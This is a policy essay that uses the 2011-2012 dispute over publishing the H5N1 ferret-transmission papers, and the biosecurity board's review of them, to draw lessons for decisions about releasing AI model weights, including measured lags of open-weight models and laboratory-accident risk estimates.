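# What the gain-of-function publication dispute teaches about releasing AI model weights

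## The bird flu papers of 2011 and the release of model weights

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new or stronger property, such as the ability to spread more easily. The best-known dispute over publishing such work began in 2011, when a US advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave crucial details out of two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The papers described viruses that could pass between ferrets through the air. Four months later the board changed its mind and recommended publishing both.

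AI companies now face a similar decision. A company can keep a model on its own servers and sell access to it, or it can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run and alter it. The risks can overlap with those of the flu papers. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written for some 30 governments and international bodies, notes that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards are much easier to remove from a model whose weights are public.

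### From the anthrax letters to an advisory board

In October 2001 several public figures in the United States received letters carrying anthrax spores. The government responded by spending billions of dollars on defence against bioterrorism, much of it on pathogen research, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a history of the affair first published in *Nature* in May 2012. The letters also hurt biologists' standing and made Washington nervous about pathogen researchers even as it funded more of their work. Officials said the attacker was most likely a microbiologist working in the US who had obtained the strain from a culture collection, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* calls the result a crisis for science.

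Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to handle research that could help a bioterrorist as well as a doctor. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), is usually called the Fink report after the panel's chair, Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel warned that someone might steal a dangerous agent from a laboratory or use the results and techniques of research to create a new one. Locks and inventories help prevent theft, but they can't stop someone from using a published result.

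The panel picked out seven types of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, nicknamed the "deadly sins", including experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen more lethal, help it spread more easily or change the range of hosts it can infect. The panel did not want to ban any of these experiments. It admitted that the new biodefence money would fund the very research likely to pose the worst dilemmas, and it wanted researchers and government to talk to each other early. It proposed that the biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 US institutions would have to approve the seven types of experiment, and that a new national board would sit above those committees. The panel advised the government to keep out of scientific publishing and let scientists and journals screen their own papers. It also doubted that rules for US researchers alone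 would achieve much, since biological tools and information had already spread so widely.

The new board was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, swore in its members in June 2005. The board gives advice but cannot forbid publication. Its first test came that year, with two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 "Spanish flu" virus, and it recommended publishing both in full. It first recommended withholding information when it reviewed the ferret papers.

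### The ferret experiments

H5N1 began to devastate bird populations in 1997. It rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it had killed about 59 percent of those with confirmed infections, according to a January 2012 article by board members. The article is reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The true rate may well be lower, because mild cases often go uncounted. The fear was that the virus would evolve to spread between people. In 2006 an NIH panel named that possibility as a research priority, and the NIH went on to fund projects by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked at both the University of Tokyo and the University of Wisconsin-Madison. One of the panel's members, the virologist Robert Webster, told *Nature*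 that it had looked hard at laboratory safety, but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". Paul Keim, the NSABB's acting chair, thought they should have, because the experiments fell into at least two of the categories that the Fink report had flagged as concerning.

Both teams produced flu viruses that spread between ferrets through the air. Fouchier's was a modified H5N1, and Kawaoka's was a hybrid of H5N1 and a less dangerous flu virus. Flu researchers use ferrets because their infections resemble human ones in some respects. The results therefore suggested that H5N1 could also come to spread more easily between people, but they did not show how likely this was to happen in nature.

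Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could ever acquire the ability to spread between mammals, so the finding was valuable. It was much less clear how deadly the new viruses were. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) relayed reports that they were lethal to ferrets, but two months later the researchers explained that they were not necessarily lethal.

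Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, in terms that Scientific American calls ominous. On 12 October, eight members of the NSABB began receiving the two manuscripts by FedEx, with instructions to protect them and destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined the review. After five and a half weeks, hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, the board recommended on 21 November that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The government passed this recommendation on to the authors and editors as a non-binding request. "The United States funded this research and then wanted to censor it," said David Fidler, who teaches international law at Indiana University.

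### Weights, and who keeps hold of them

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist mostly of a huge collection of numbers, called weights. A much shorter program applies them to whatever the user types. The weights hold what the model has learned through training, a long automatic process that adjusts them using huge amounts of data. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but the finished file can be copied for almost nothing.

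The weights of a hosted model stay on machines that the developer controls, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further to change its behavior or teach it new tasks, but this also happens on machines the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a safeguard that turns out to be weak, or take the model offline.

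An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users run it on their own computers or rented ones, where the developer can't see what they do with it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reviews the controls available to developers who host their models and concludes that releasing the weights permanently removes those controls.

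"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", though the two are often confused. Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it, whereas most AI developers who publish weights keep back the training data and much of the code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues in favour of open models, examined sixteen notable releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the usual definition requires. The weights are what matter for misuse, because anyone who has them can use and change the model even if they can't rebuild it from scratch. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

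The case for releasing model weights is strong, and it resembles the case for publishing the flu papers. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone. Developers can adapt it to languages with too few speakers to interest a large company, and safety researchers can study its inner workings. The company that trained the model does not know most of these people. Similarly, the flu papers could help public health laboratories, many of them in countries far from Rotterdam and Wisconsin, that were watching wild viruses for dangerous changes. In both cases, it is hard to limit access to the people who would benefit without knowing who they are.

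### What "irreversible" means

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, liked to say of publication that "you can't unring a bell." This is true, but it combines three different claims: nobody can take back the information, nobody can undo the harm, and a decision sets a precedent that is hard to reverse.

A journal can retract a paper, but copies remain in libraries and on hard drives, and readers still know what they read. Released model weights are similarly hard to recall. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers post models and code, can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users. But a determined person can still find a copy that somebody posted elsewhere or kept on a disk. People also fine-tune the models they download and publish the results, so modified versions stay in circulation after the original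 is deleted. A developer who discovers a flaw can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Even a harmless paper can't be recalled once published, so irreversibility alone shows very little. But it does make the choice lopsided, because a journal can reverse a decision to withhold a paper but not a decision to print it. Keim relied on this when he defended the board's first recommendation. He told CIDRAP News that he expected the details to get out eventually, as those of nuclear bombs had. He wanted a delay to give work on vaccines and drugs a head start.

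Deaths in a pandemic are irreversible, and board members wrote that a release of a transmissible, highly pathogenic H5N1 would be "an unimaginable catastrophe". Other kinds of harm stop once defenders act. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by a research group that measures AI progress, describes a case from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack stops working on a computer once its owner installs the update, although the weights of GLM 5.3 will remain available indefinitely.

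So a release that nobody can recall may lead to harm that people can contain. Conversely, the developer of a hosted model can cut off an attacker in seconds and still be too late, if the attacker already has what he wanted. Hosting is useful because it keeps access reversible, but it doesn't guarantee that the damage can be reversed.

**Precedent.** The board called its recommendation unprecedented, and its members wrote that they had considered the harm the precedent might do. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was at first uneasy about withholding anything because he saw "a slippery slope". The 1918 flu papers had raised many of the same issues, and Keim later had regrets about the 2005 decision on them, a precedent for openness, because of the effect it would have had on policy.

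Releasing an AI model can set a precedent by changing how the risk of later releases is measured. People often judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools and information. Those tools include every earlier open-weight model, so each release raises the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small, individually acceptable steps can add up to a large increase in risk. Still, precedent is the weakest of the three kinds of irreversibility, because it can be reversed. The NSABB set a precedent in November 2011 and dropped it in March 2012, but no one has ever undone the publication of a paper.

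### The comparison in AI policy

AI researchers were drawing on this history before open-weight models were powerful enough to make the question pressing. In February 2017 a group met in Oxford to discuss what criminals, terrorists and hostile governments might do with AI. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), came out a year later, with 26 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI. AI research at the time was open almost by default, and the report asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a result or withhold it. It cited the biosecurity community's debate over how much to disclose about gain-of-function research as a model of the kind of discussion it described as "healthy and necessary".

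They admired the debate, but they did not say that the NSABB had reached the right answer or that AI needed an NSABB. They proposed studying several options: assessing the risks of a result before publication, giving users central access to a capability without handing over the technology, and sharing some results only with organisations that meet certain conditions. They also saw a risk that companies might cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real motive was commercial.

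Their appendix describes openness as a matter of degree, ranging from a vague description of an achievement, through an outline of the method, to source code and trained models with tutorials. The more a developer shares, the less skill and computing power someone else needs to reproduce the capability. Released weights are at the most open end of that scale, while a scientific paper is usually in the middle because the reader still has to reproduce the result.

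The question became practical in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing worries about malicious use. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) reports that some researchers welcomed the decision, while prominent critics called it futile or suspected a publicity stunt. The paper also notes that biology had dealt with dual-use research well before AI did.

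*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), however, argues that fields vary widely, so a disclosure norm that suits one may be wrong for AI. It focuses on computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders fix it, and concludes that this benefit of openness is probably weaker in AI. The same warning applies just as much to lessons from virology.

People still use the comparison, sometimes carelessly. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), on systems in which AI agents carry out research, cites the H5N1 controversy as evidence that dissemination may be restricted when there is a severe public health hazard. The case is odd evidence for that, because although the board asked for restriction, nobody found a workable way to carry it out, and the board then recommended publication.

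### How far open-weight models are behind

How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. In late 2026 they trail the hosted ones by months. If they trailed by ten years, few people would worry about them.

The most recent figures come from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He took the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, and looked up when a publicly available hosted model had first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first hosted model to reach its score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4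 November. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the real lag is larger.

Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, using its own general index, put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. This may be because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. If so, the public scores slightly overstate how well open-weight models perform.

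Skill at attacking computer systems is more relevant to misuse than a general index, and open-weight models seem to lag further behind on it. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a figure near the top of AISI's newer range, using different tests and a newer model. Two measurements made in different ways are not enough to establish a steady trend. None of these studies measured the corresponding gap in biology, where the comparison with the flu papers is closest.

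Keim hoped in 2011 that withholding the details would allow some time for vaccines and drugs. AISI similarly describes the lag in cyber skills as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best hosted models. On present evidence, a company that withholds its most capable weights can expect about half a year before someone else publishes a comparable model.

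## How the biosecurity board weighed publication

The NSABB's first decision was a quick, unanimous approval of two papers about the 1918 flu virus, and it probably made no difference to what appeared in print. *Science* had already consulted the heads of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, and the NIH office that supports the board, who all thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted at the last minute that the board look at the work too. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, maintained that he could and would have published regardless of the board's decision, because US policy left research open unless the government had classified it.

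Anthony Fauci, who ran the infectious disease institute, and Julie Gerberding, who ran the Centers for Disease Control, defended the decision in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2005). They argued that the papers would help scientists notice dangerous changes in H5N1 and find targets for new drugs and vaccines. The techniques were not new, so anyone with the will and the means could already do similar work. They called the benefits "certain" and the risks "theoretical", which made the decision look easy. The board asked for only one change, a clearer account of the public health benefits, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, a *Nature* report from January 2012.

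Keim later regretted the decision and wished the board had had more time to make it. A more careful review in 2005 might have given the government some rules before it funded the ferret experiments.

### Autumn 2011: harm against benefit

The ferret papers also reached the board late. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, writes in *H5N1* that somebody showed the manuscripts to the White House's national security staff, who took their concerns to the health department, which then asked the board for advice. The board could not have stepped in earlier, because it could review only what the department sent it.

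The department wanted to know whether others could misuse the results, how the risks of publishing compared with the benefits, and how the researchers should communicate the work. The board's members described their reasoning in the January 2012 article that the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprinted. To judge the harm, they had to consider what an attacker might want and be able to do, how vulnerable the public was, and how well prepared health services were for a deliberate or accidental release. Without putting numbers on any of this, they concluded that the potential harm was of "unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefits of full publication. They worried mainly about deliberate misuse, but they also feared that publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accident more likely.

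The most important benefit of publication was the warning that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and governments could act on that warning without knowing exactly how the researchers had made their viruses. Redacting those details therefore seemed to keep most of the benefit and remove most of the danger. Casadevall dropped his objection to withholding details once he saw how easily others could repeat the experiments. He told *Nature*, in the history that *Scientific American* reprinted, that the board did not want to "put a recipe out there".

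Osterholm's remark that nobody can unring a bell was part of this argument. He supported the research but appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a grave harm before anyone has shown that it is likely. The principle gave the board a reason to withhold the details even though nobody could say how likely misuse was.

Withholding can also do irreversible harm. "Nature itself is the most dangerous bioterrorist," Fauci said at a hearing in April 2012, according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012). If H5N1 had started to spread between people that year while health laboratories lacked details that would have helped them spot it, nobody could have undone the resulting deaths. Osterholm's argument works only for someone who already believes that the details would help attackers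 more than they would help the laboratories.

The members were less united than their article suggests. All of them opposed full publication, but their vote to choose redaction instead was split, according to *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012).

### The WHO meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to discuss what to do with the papers and the viruses. Some had done the research, and others knew its contents or had a role in overseeing or publishing it. Representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating also came. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both sat on the NSABB, describe the participants in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) as almost exclusively influenza researchers. The WHO limited the agenda to practical questions about access to the findings and the handling of the viruses, and left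 the wider arguments about such research for a later meeting.

The participants read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security, and the researchers gave short presentations. The group agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, because public health laboratories needed the findings urgently and nobody could quickly build a system for sharing the missing details. Some participants added that the methods were familiar, so a knowledgeable scientist could work them out anyway. The group preferred full disclosure from a public health perspective, but first wanted a plan for explaining the decision to the public and a review of laboratory safety.

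The flu researchers at the meeting were well qualified to judge what flu laboratories could do with the data, but much less qualified to judge the risk of terrorism, and their field stood to gain from publication. The meeting still changed the course of the dispute. Fouchier and Kawaoka cleared up the misunderstanding about how lethal their viruses were to ferrets, and both revised their papers. The US government then reconvened the NSABB to consider the new versions.

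### The test in March 2012

The board met at the NIH at seven in the morning on 29 March. The members read the revised papers in silence for two hours while some 60 officials and other observers watched. They then heard from the researchers, including Fouchier, whom they questioned for about two hours, and from public health officials, journal editors and security experts. They also received a classified briefing from US intelligence officials. They voted the next day.

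NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) starts from a presumption of openness. The board wrote that it strongly supported unrestricted communication of research unless one of two conditions held:

- someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant and near-term risk to public health and safety; or
- the risks of misuse were so significant that no amount of potential benefit could justify them.

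The March standard made it harder to withhold a paper than the weighing the members had described in January, when it was enough that the harm exceeded the benefit. In March, anyone who wanted to withhold a paper had to show either that serious misuse was both direct and near-term, or that no benefit could justify the risk. A paper that could help someone cause a pandemic, but only after ten years of further work, poses no near-term risk, so the board could withhold it only by finding that no benefit could justify the risk. The board gave no method for telling when a risk is that large. Most of the argument in March was about near-term misuse.

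| | Majority | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the data "immediately enabling"? | No. Neither paper appears to describe a virus that is both highly pathogenic and able to spread between ferrets through the air. | Fouchier's are. His viruses spread between ferrets and appear to be as pathogenic as the H5N1 strain he started from. Kawaoka's data are less enabling, because he used less virulent strains. |
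| How useful are they for surveillance? | They may improve the monitoring of animals and people, the assessment of circulating strains and decisions about vaccine stockpiles, though this needs more research. | They may not help soon. Viruses in nature may evolve differently, and existing surveillance is poorly equipped to catch a dangerous strain before it spreads. Attention to the laboratory findings could even distract from more important changes. |
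| What would withholding cost international cooperation? | Possibly a great deal. Other countries might conclude that the US was keeping useful health information from them, and stop collaborating. | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits of sharing Fouchier's data are unlikely to arrive in full in the near term. |

The 18 members present voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, "but not as currently written". The board wanted some scientific clarifications, and it warned Fouchier not to add anything that would let a reader make a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible. The health secretary and the NIH's director, Francis Collins, accepted both recommendations in April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012),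 Collins wrote that the government shared the majority's reasons, which were that the information would help surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. In January the members had written that one of the new viruses remained highly pathogenic. By March only the minority still believed this. The experiments could not settle the question. The participants in Geneva had noted that neither study was designed to measure how deadly the viruses were, and Keim told the Senate committee that the researchers had used relatively few ferrets.

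At the same hearing Fauci said that ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not die. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and opposed publication, pointed out that the virus, like wild H5N1, killed ferrets when researchers put it into their windpipes. Both statements can be true, and neither shows what the virus would do to people. Keim said that even the 12 who voted to publish were uneasy about this.

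### What moved the vote

Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, report that Kawaoka attributed the board's decision to a better understanding of the facts and of what the work meant for public health. This explanation is plausible for his own paper. Even Osterholm voted to publish it, and it had become clear that the hybrid virus was not very pathogenic.

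The explanation fits Fouchier's paper less well. The revised manuscript explained the benefits and safety measures more fully, but Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against it, saw no new data that made the virus look less transmissible or less virulent. The members had also seen new, unpublished information about H5N1 in the wild, and the majority cited it as a reason to think the findings would help surveillance. That is a reason to value the paper more highly, but it doesn't affect whether a terrorist could use it.

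Two other things had changed since November, and both came from the government. One was the intelligence briefing. Keim testified that many members came away thinking that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences because international agreements on flu were fragile. He thought the briefing had "a great effect" on the decision, but admitted that the members had to take it "on faith", because the briefers spoke at the "secret" level and the evidence behind their conclusions was classified higher.

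The board also lost its preferred option when Collins told members that legal obstacles made it impossible to set up a system for selective sharing quickly. Such a system could endanger a 2011 agreement on sharing flu samples and information between countries, which the WHO had spent years negotiating. Officials in places such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, took "redaction" as a euphemism for keeping the data from them. Imperiale and Casadevall describe Collins's news as "forcing a yes-or-no decision on whether to publish".

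It is hard to say how many votes this changed, but if four of the 12 had voted the other way, the majority would have gone against Fouchier's paper. Keim and several other members said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. Keim would not reveal his vote, so these members may not all have been among the 12. But because several members wanted a third option that was unavailable, the board had not really changed its mind about the first two.

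The board was also partly responsible for its weak position. In January, when critics asked how the government would share the withheld details, Keim replied that working this out was "not our job". The board had recommended sharing the details without finding out whether anyone could do it, so it had little basis for disputing officials who said in March that they couldn't.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought the government should never have funded the research, called the reversal a practical decision. Much of the information was already public, he said, and the rest would probably have leaked. During the meeting, the government also released a new policy on reviewing risky research. This may have helped persuade members, since they could expect reviewers to catch the next such project earlier.

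### Complaints about the evidence

Osterholm objected to the whole meeting in a letter to the NIH on 12 April, and the letter leaked within days. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises it in detail, though Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News. He wrote that the NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials wanted a way out of an awkward situation more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits, but he did not allege a sinister motive.

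He complained that the board heard about how easily others could repeat the work only from scientists who did similar research and had a stake in the answer. He also said it heard from nobody who did H5N1 surveillance in animals on the ground. People who did this work had told him that the data would change little in the affected countries without major new funding. He called the intelligence briefing one of the most useless he had ever heard, partly because it left out the danger of rogue scientists or careless laboratories repeating the experiments.

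Osterholm also quoted an unnamed flu virologist who was undecided about the best policy but feared "a rush to judgment for full publication within our own research community", according to parts of his letter reposted by the blog Pandemic Information News (*Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health*, 2012).

Relman felt that the process was unbalanced and said he had too little time to assess new data that no outside scientist had reviewed.

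Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, answered Osterholm point by point, as CIDRAP News reported in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said he had misunderstood the task, which was to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider the earlier decision. She added that the NIH had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and he had not commented on it. In her view, the board did not need outside experts to assess the techniques because its own members were experts. She also said that a Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official had attended to represent the surveillance perspective, and that many members had told her they found the security briefing thorough.

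Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that Osterholm said he had recommended several disinterested experts and that the NIH did not invite them. Patterson contradicted him, saying the NIH had received no such suggestions, and Fauci told the senators the same.

Keim's response is the most useful because he conceded to the Senate committee that the witness list was biased. He said the main witnesses were the two researchers, who wanted their papers in prestigious journals, and a third scientist who collaborated with them. He didn't think this had done much damage, since the board members were experienced scientists who examined other people's data for a living.

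That defence is fair for the questions about virology but poor for the intelligence briefing, where the members had no data to examine. Keim himself said the board was "perhaps a little bit naive" there. Fauci was content to trust the Director of National Intelligence. But Osterholm complained that the briefers had left out some of the people who might misuse the papers, and trusting the briefers does not answer that complaint.

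### The NIH's several roles

The NIH had funded both experiments. It also ran the board's office and planned the March meeting, and its director told the board that selective sharing would not work. Many of the board's scientists depended on NIH grants. Fauci, whose institute had paid for the research, sat on the board as a non-voting member.

Some members may have feared for their funding. "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind," Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist who had been on the board from the start, told *Nature*. He said that he followed his conscience in the end and favoured publishing both papers. Fauci called the idea that his institute would take revenge on members for their votes "preposterous". Nobody has produced evidence of any threat, and six members voted against the funder's evident preference.

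But the NIH could influence the decision without threatening anyone, because it chose the witnesses and described the options. It would have done both even if every member had been financially independent of it. Ehrlich, who voted with the minority, concluded that the government should replace the board with a presidential commission. The commission would have access to security information, have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings and set its own agenda. The agency that funded a piece of research would have only a limited part in discussing it.

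The government later took a partial step in this direction. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, explains that a 2013 framework for flu research sent the riskiest proposals to the health department, one level above the agency that would fund them, partly to reduce conflicts of interest. This made the review somewhat more independent of the funder, but not fully, because the NIH is part of the health department.

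The board's members had sworn to keep the papers confidential, so they could not correct the leaks and mistaken reports that followed. Ehrlich thought this hurt the board's credibility. PRI (2016) reports that politics in and around the board also made intelligence analysts doubt its recommendations and its expertise.

### What a body judging model weights could copy

A board advising on whether a company should release a new model's weights could adopt much of the March procedure. The NSABB stated its test in writing and started from a presumption in favour of openness, so anyone who wanted to withhold a paper had to give a particular kind of reason. It judged the two papers separately, though the press and politicians usually treated them as one. It also published the minority's findings next to the majority's. Readers can therefore see that the members disagreed about how dangerous one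 virus was, and much less about the value of openness, which the 12 to 6 vote alone would not have shown.

The wording of the test would need to change for model weights. "Near-term" is a reasonable limit for a paper, because readers must repeat difficult experiments before they can use its findings. Someone who downloads a model can run it the same day, and other people may keep improving it for years. A model might therefore pass a near-term test at release and fail it a year later, when nobody can take the model back. The body would have to decide and state how far ahead to look.

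A body reviewing the release of model weights would have one advantage over the NSABB. That board had to choose between sharing the details with everyone and with no one, because nobody had built a way to share them selectively. A company that hosts its model already has something similar, so it can withhold the weights and still let people use the model. This weakens the argument about what is lost by withholding, which strongly influenced the board in March 2012, but does not remove it. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company still couldn't use a hosted model on them. The reviewing body should find out which options are available before it recommends one.

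The hardest problem for a panel reviewing model releases would be getting evidence it could rely on. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014) describes the flu dispute as a case in which a government hired specialists who inevitably knew more about the work than it did and had their own reasons to publish. A company that wants to release a model is in the same position as Fouchier was when he faced the board. It has run most of the tests, it chooses which to present, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Questioning the company is therefore not enough, and a panel that relied on its presentation would needlessly give up the chance to test the model before release. The NSABB had no such chance, since it could hardly have repeated the ferret experiments in a few weeks.

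Intelligence briefings would cause the same trouble as in 2012, unless some members had clearance to see the evidence behind the conclusions. Money would also cause trouble again, because academic experts on AI may depend on the large developers for grants, computing power or future jobs, much as the biologists depended on the NIH. A government department that promotes the AI industry or buys its products would also be a poor host for the body.

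Finally, a board that can only advise depends on the willingness of the people it advises to wait. The NSABB could review the ferret papers a second time because *Science* and *Nature* held them back for months while the argument went on. Kennedy had made clear in 2005 that an editor could publish anyway. A company with a finished model and a competitor close behind has a much stronger reason than a journal to go ahead. Ehrlich asked who would have the final say even under her own proposed commission, and how anyone would enforce it, but did not answer.

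## Estimating the harm of a release that cannot be undone

The NSABB judged the ferret papers without putting a number on any of the risks. Several people have since tried to calculate such risks, first for viruses and more recently for AI models. Most of the work on viruses is about laboratory accidents. Hardly anyone has calculated the harm a terrorist could do with a published paper, although that was the board's main worry.

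### Deaths per laboratory-year

In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who in 2012 had opposed publication of Fouchier's paper, backed the pause and argued that funders should require a quantitative risk assessment before approving such work. They included a rough assessment for a virulent flu virus that spreads easily.

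One estimate of the pandemic risk from gain-of-function research multiplies two probabilities. The first is the chance of a staff infection. US laboratories that handle the most tightly regulated pathogens had reported four in about 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or roughly 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. The second is the chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak, which was 5 to 60 percent in models of how flu spreads. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this research.

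For the size of the pandemic, they assumed that the virus would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's 7 billion people, as past flu pandemics had, and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. This comes to somewhere between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. Multiplying by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected toll of roughly 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. (The article first printed a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths for the pandemic, which its own inputs do not produce, and an erratum corrected the totals. The old figures are still in circulation.)

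An expected toll is an average, so it doesn't describe any real year. Even at the high end of the range, nothing happens in 999 laboratory-years out of 1,000. The range is also very wide, mostly because the share of infected people who die varies by a factor of 60.

Lipsitch and Inglesby repeated the calculation with records from the laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That rate is about a 1 percent chance of infection per full-time worker-year, and it gives an expected toll of 10,000 to about 10 million deaths per worker-year. They acknowledged that their figures could be too high, since most such work happens in laboratories with extra precautions and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The figures could also be too low, partly because other countries may have weaker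 safety standards than the US.

They wanted funders to be just as strict about benefits. Money spent on these experiments could have gone to other flu research, or to vaccines and surveillance, so the benefit that counts is what the experiments add beyond what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

### Once in 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier started from the same accident reports and reached a very different answer. He calculated that an infection in his Rotterdam laboratory would spread to someone else less than once every 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

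None of the infections in the reports involved a virus, so he began with a rate of less than one in 70,000 person-years. He divided that by 10 to allow for his laboratory's airtight cabinets, training and rule that people handle animals in pairs, though he admitted that nobody knew how much these measures helped. He then assumed that vaccination would prevent 65 percent of the remaining infections and that prompt antiviral treatment would prevent 80 percent of those left. If a worker caught the virus anyway, he assumed that the vaccine and drugs would make the worker shed 100 times less virus and that quarantine would cut the number of contacts by a factor of 100. He also assumed that a virus adapted to ferrets would be half as transmissible in people.

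The table compares the two calculations per worker-year, using the 1 percent infection rate from the 2014 article.

| | 2014 estimate | 2015 reply | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a worker catches the virus, before special precautions | 1% | under 0.0014% | 700 |
| Reduction for the laboratory's precautions | none | divide by 140 | 140 |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% | 20,000 |
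| Chance of an outbreak | 0.05–0.6% | 1 in 4 trillion to 1 in 330 billion | 2 billion |

The ratio of 700 in the first row depends heavily on which accident records are used. It would have been 4 if both sides had used the national reports. The largest disagreement is about what happens after a worker catches the virus, a question on which Fouchier had almost no data. Most of that disagreement comes from his two factors of 100.

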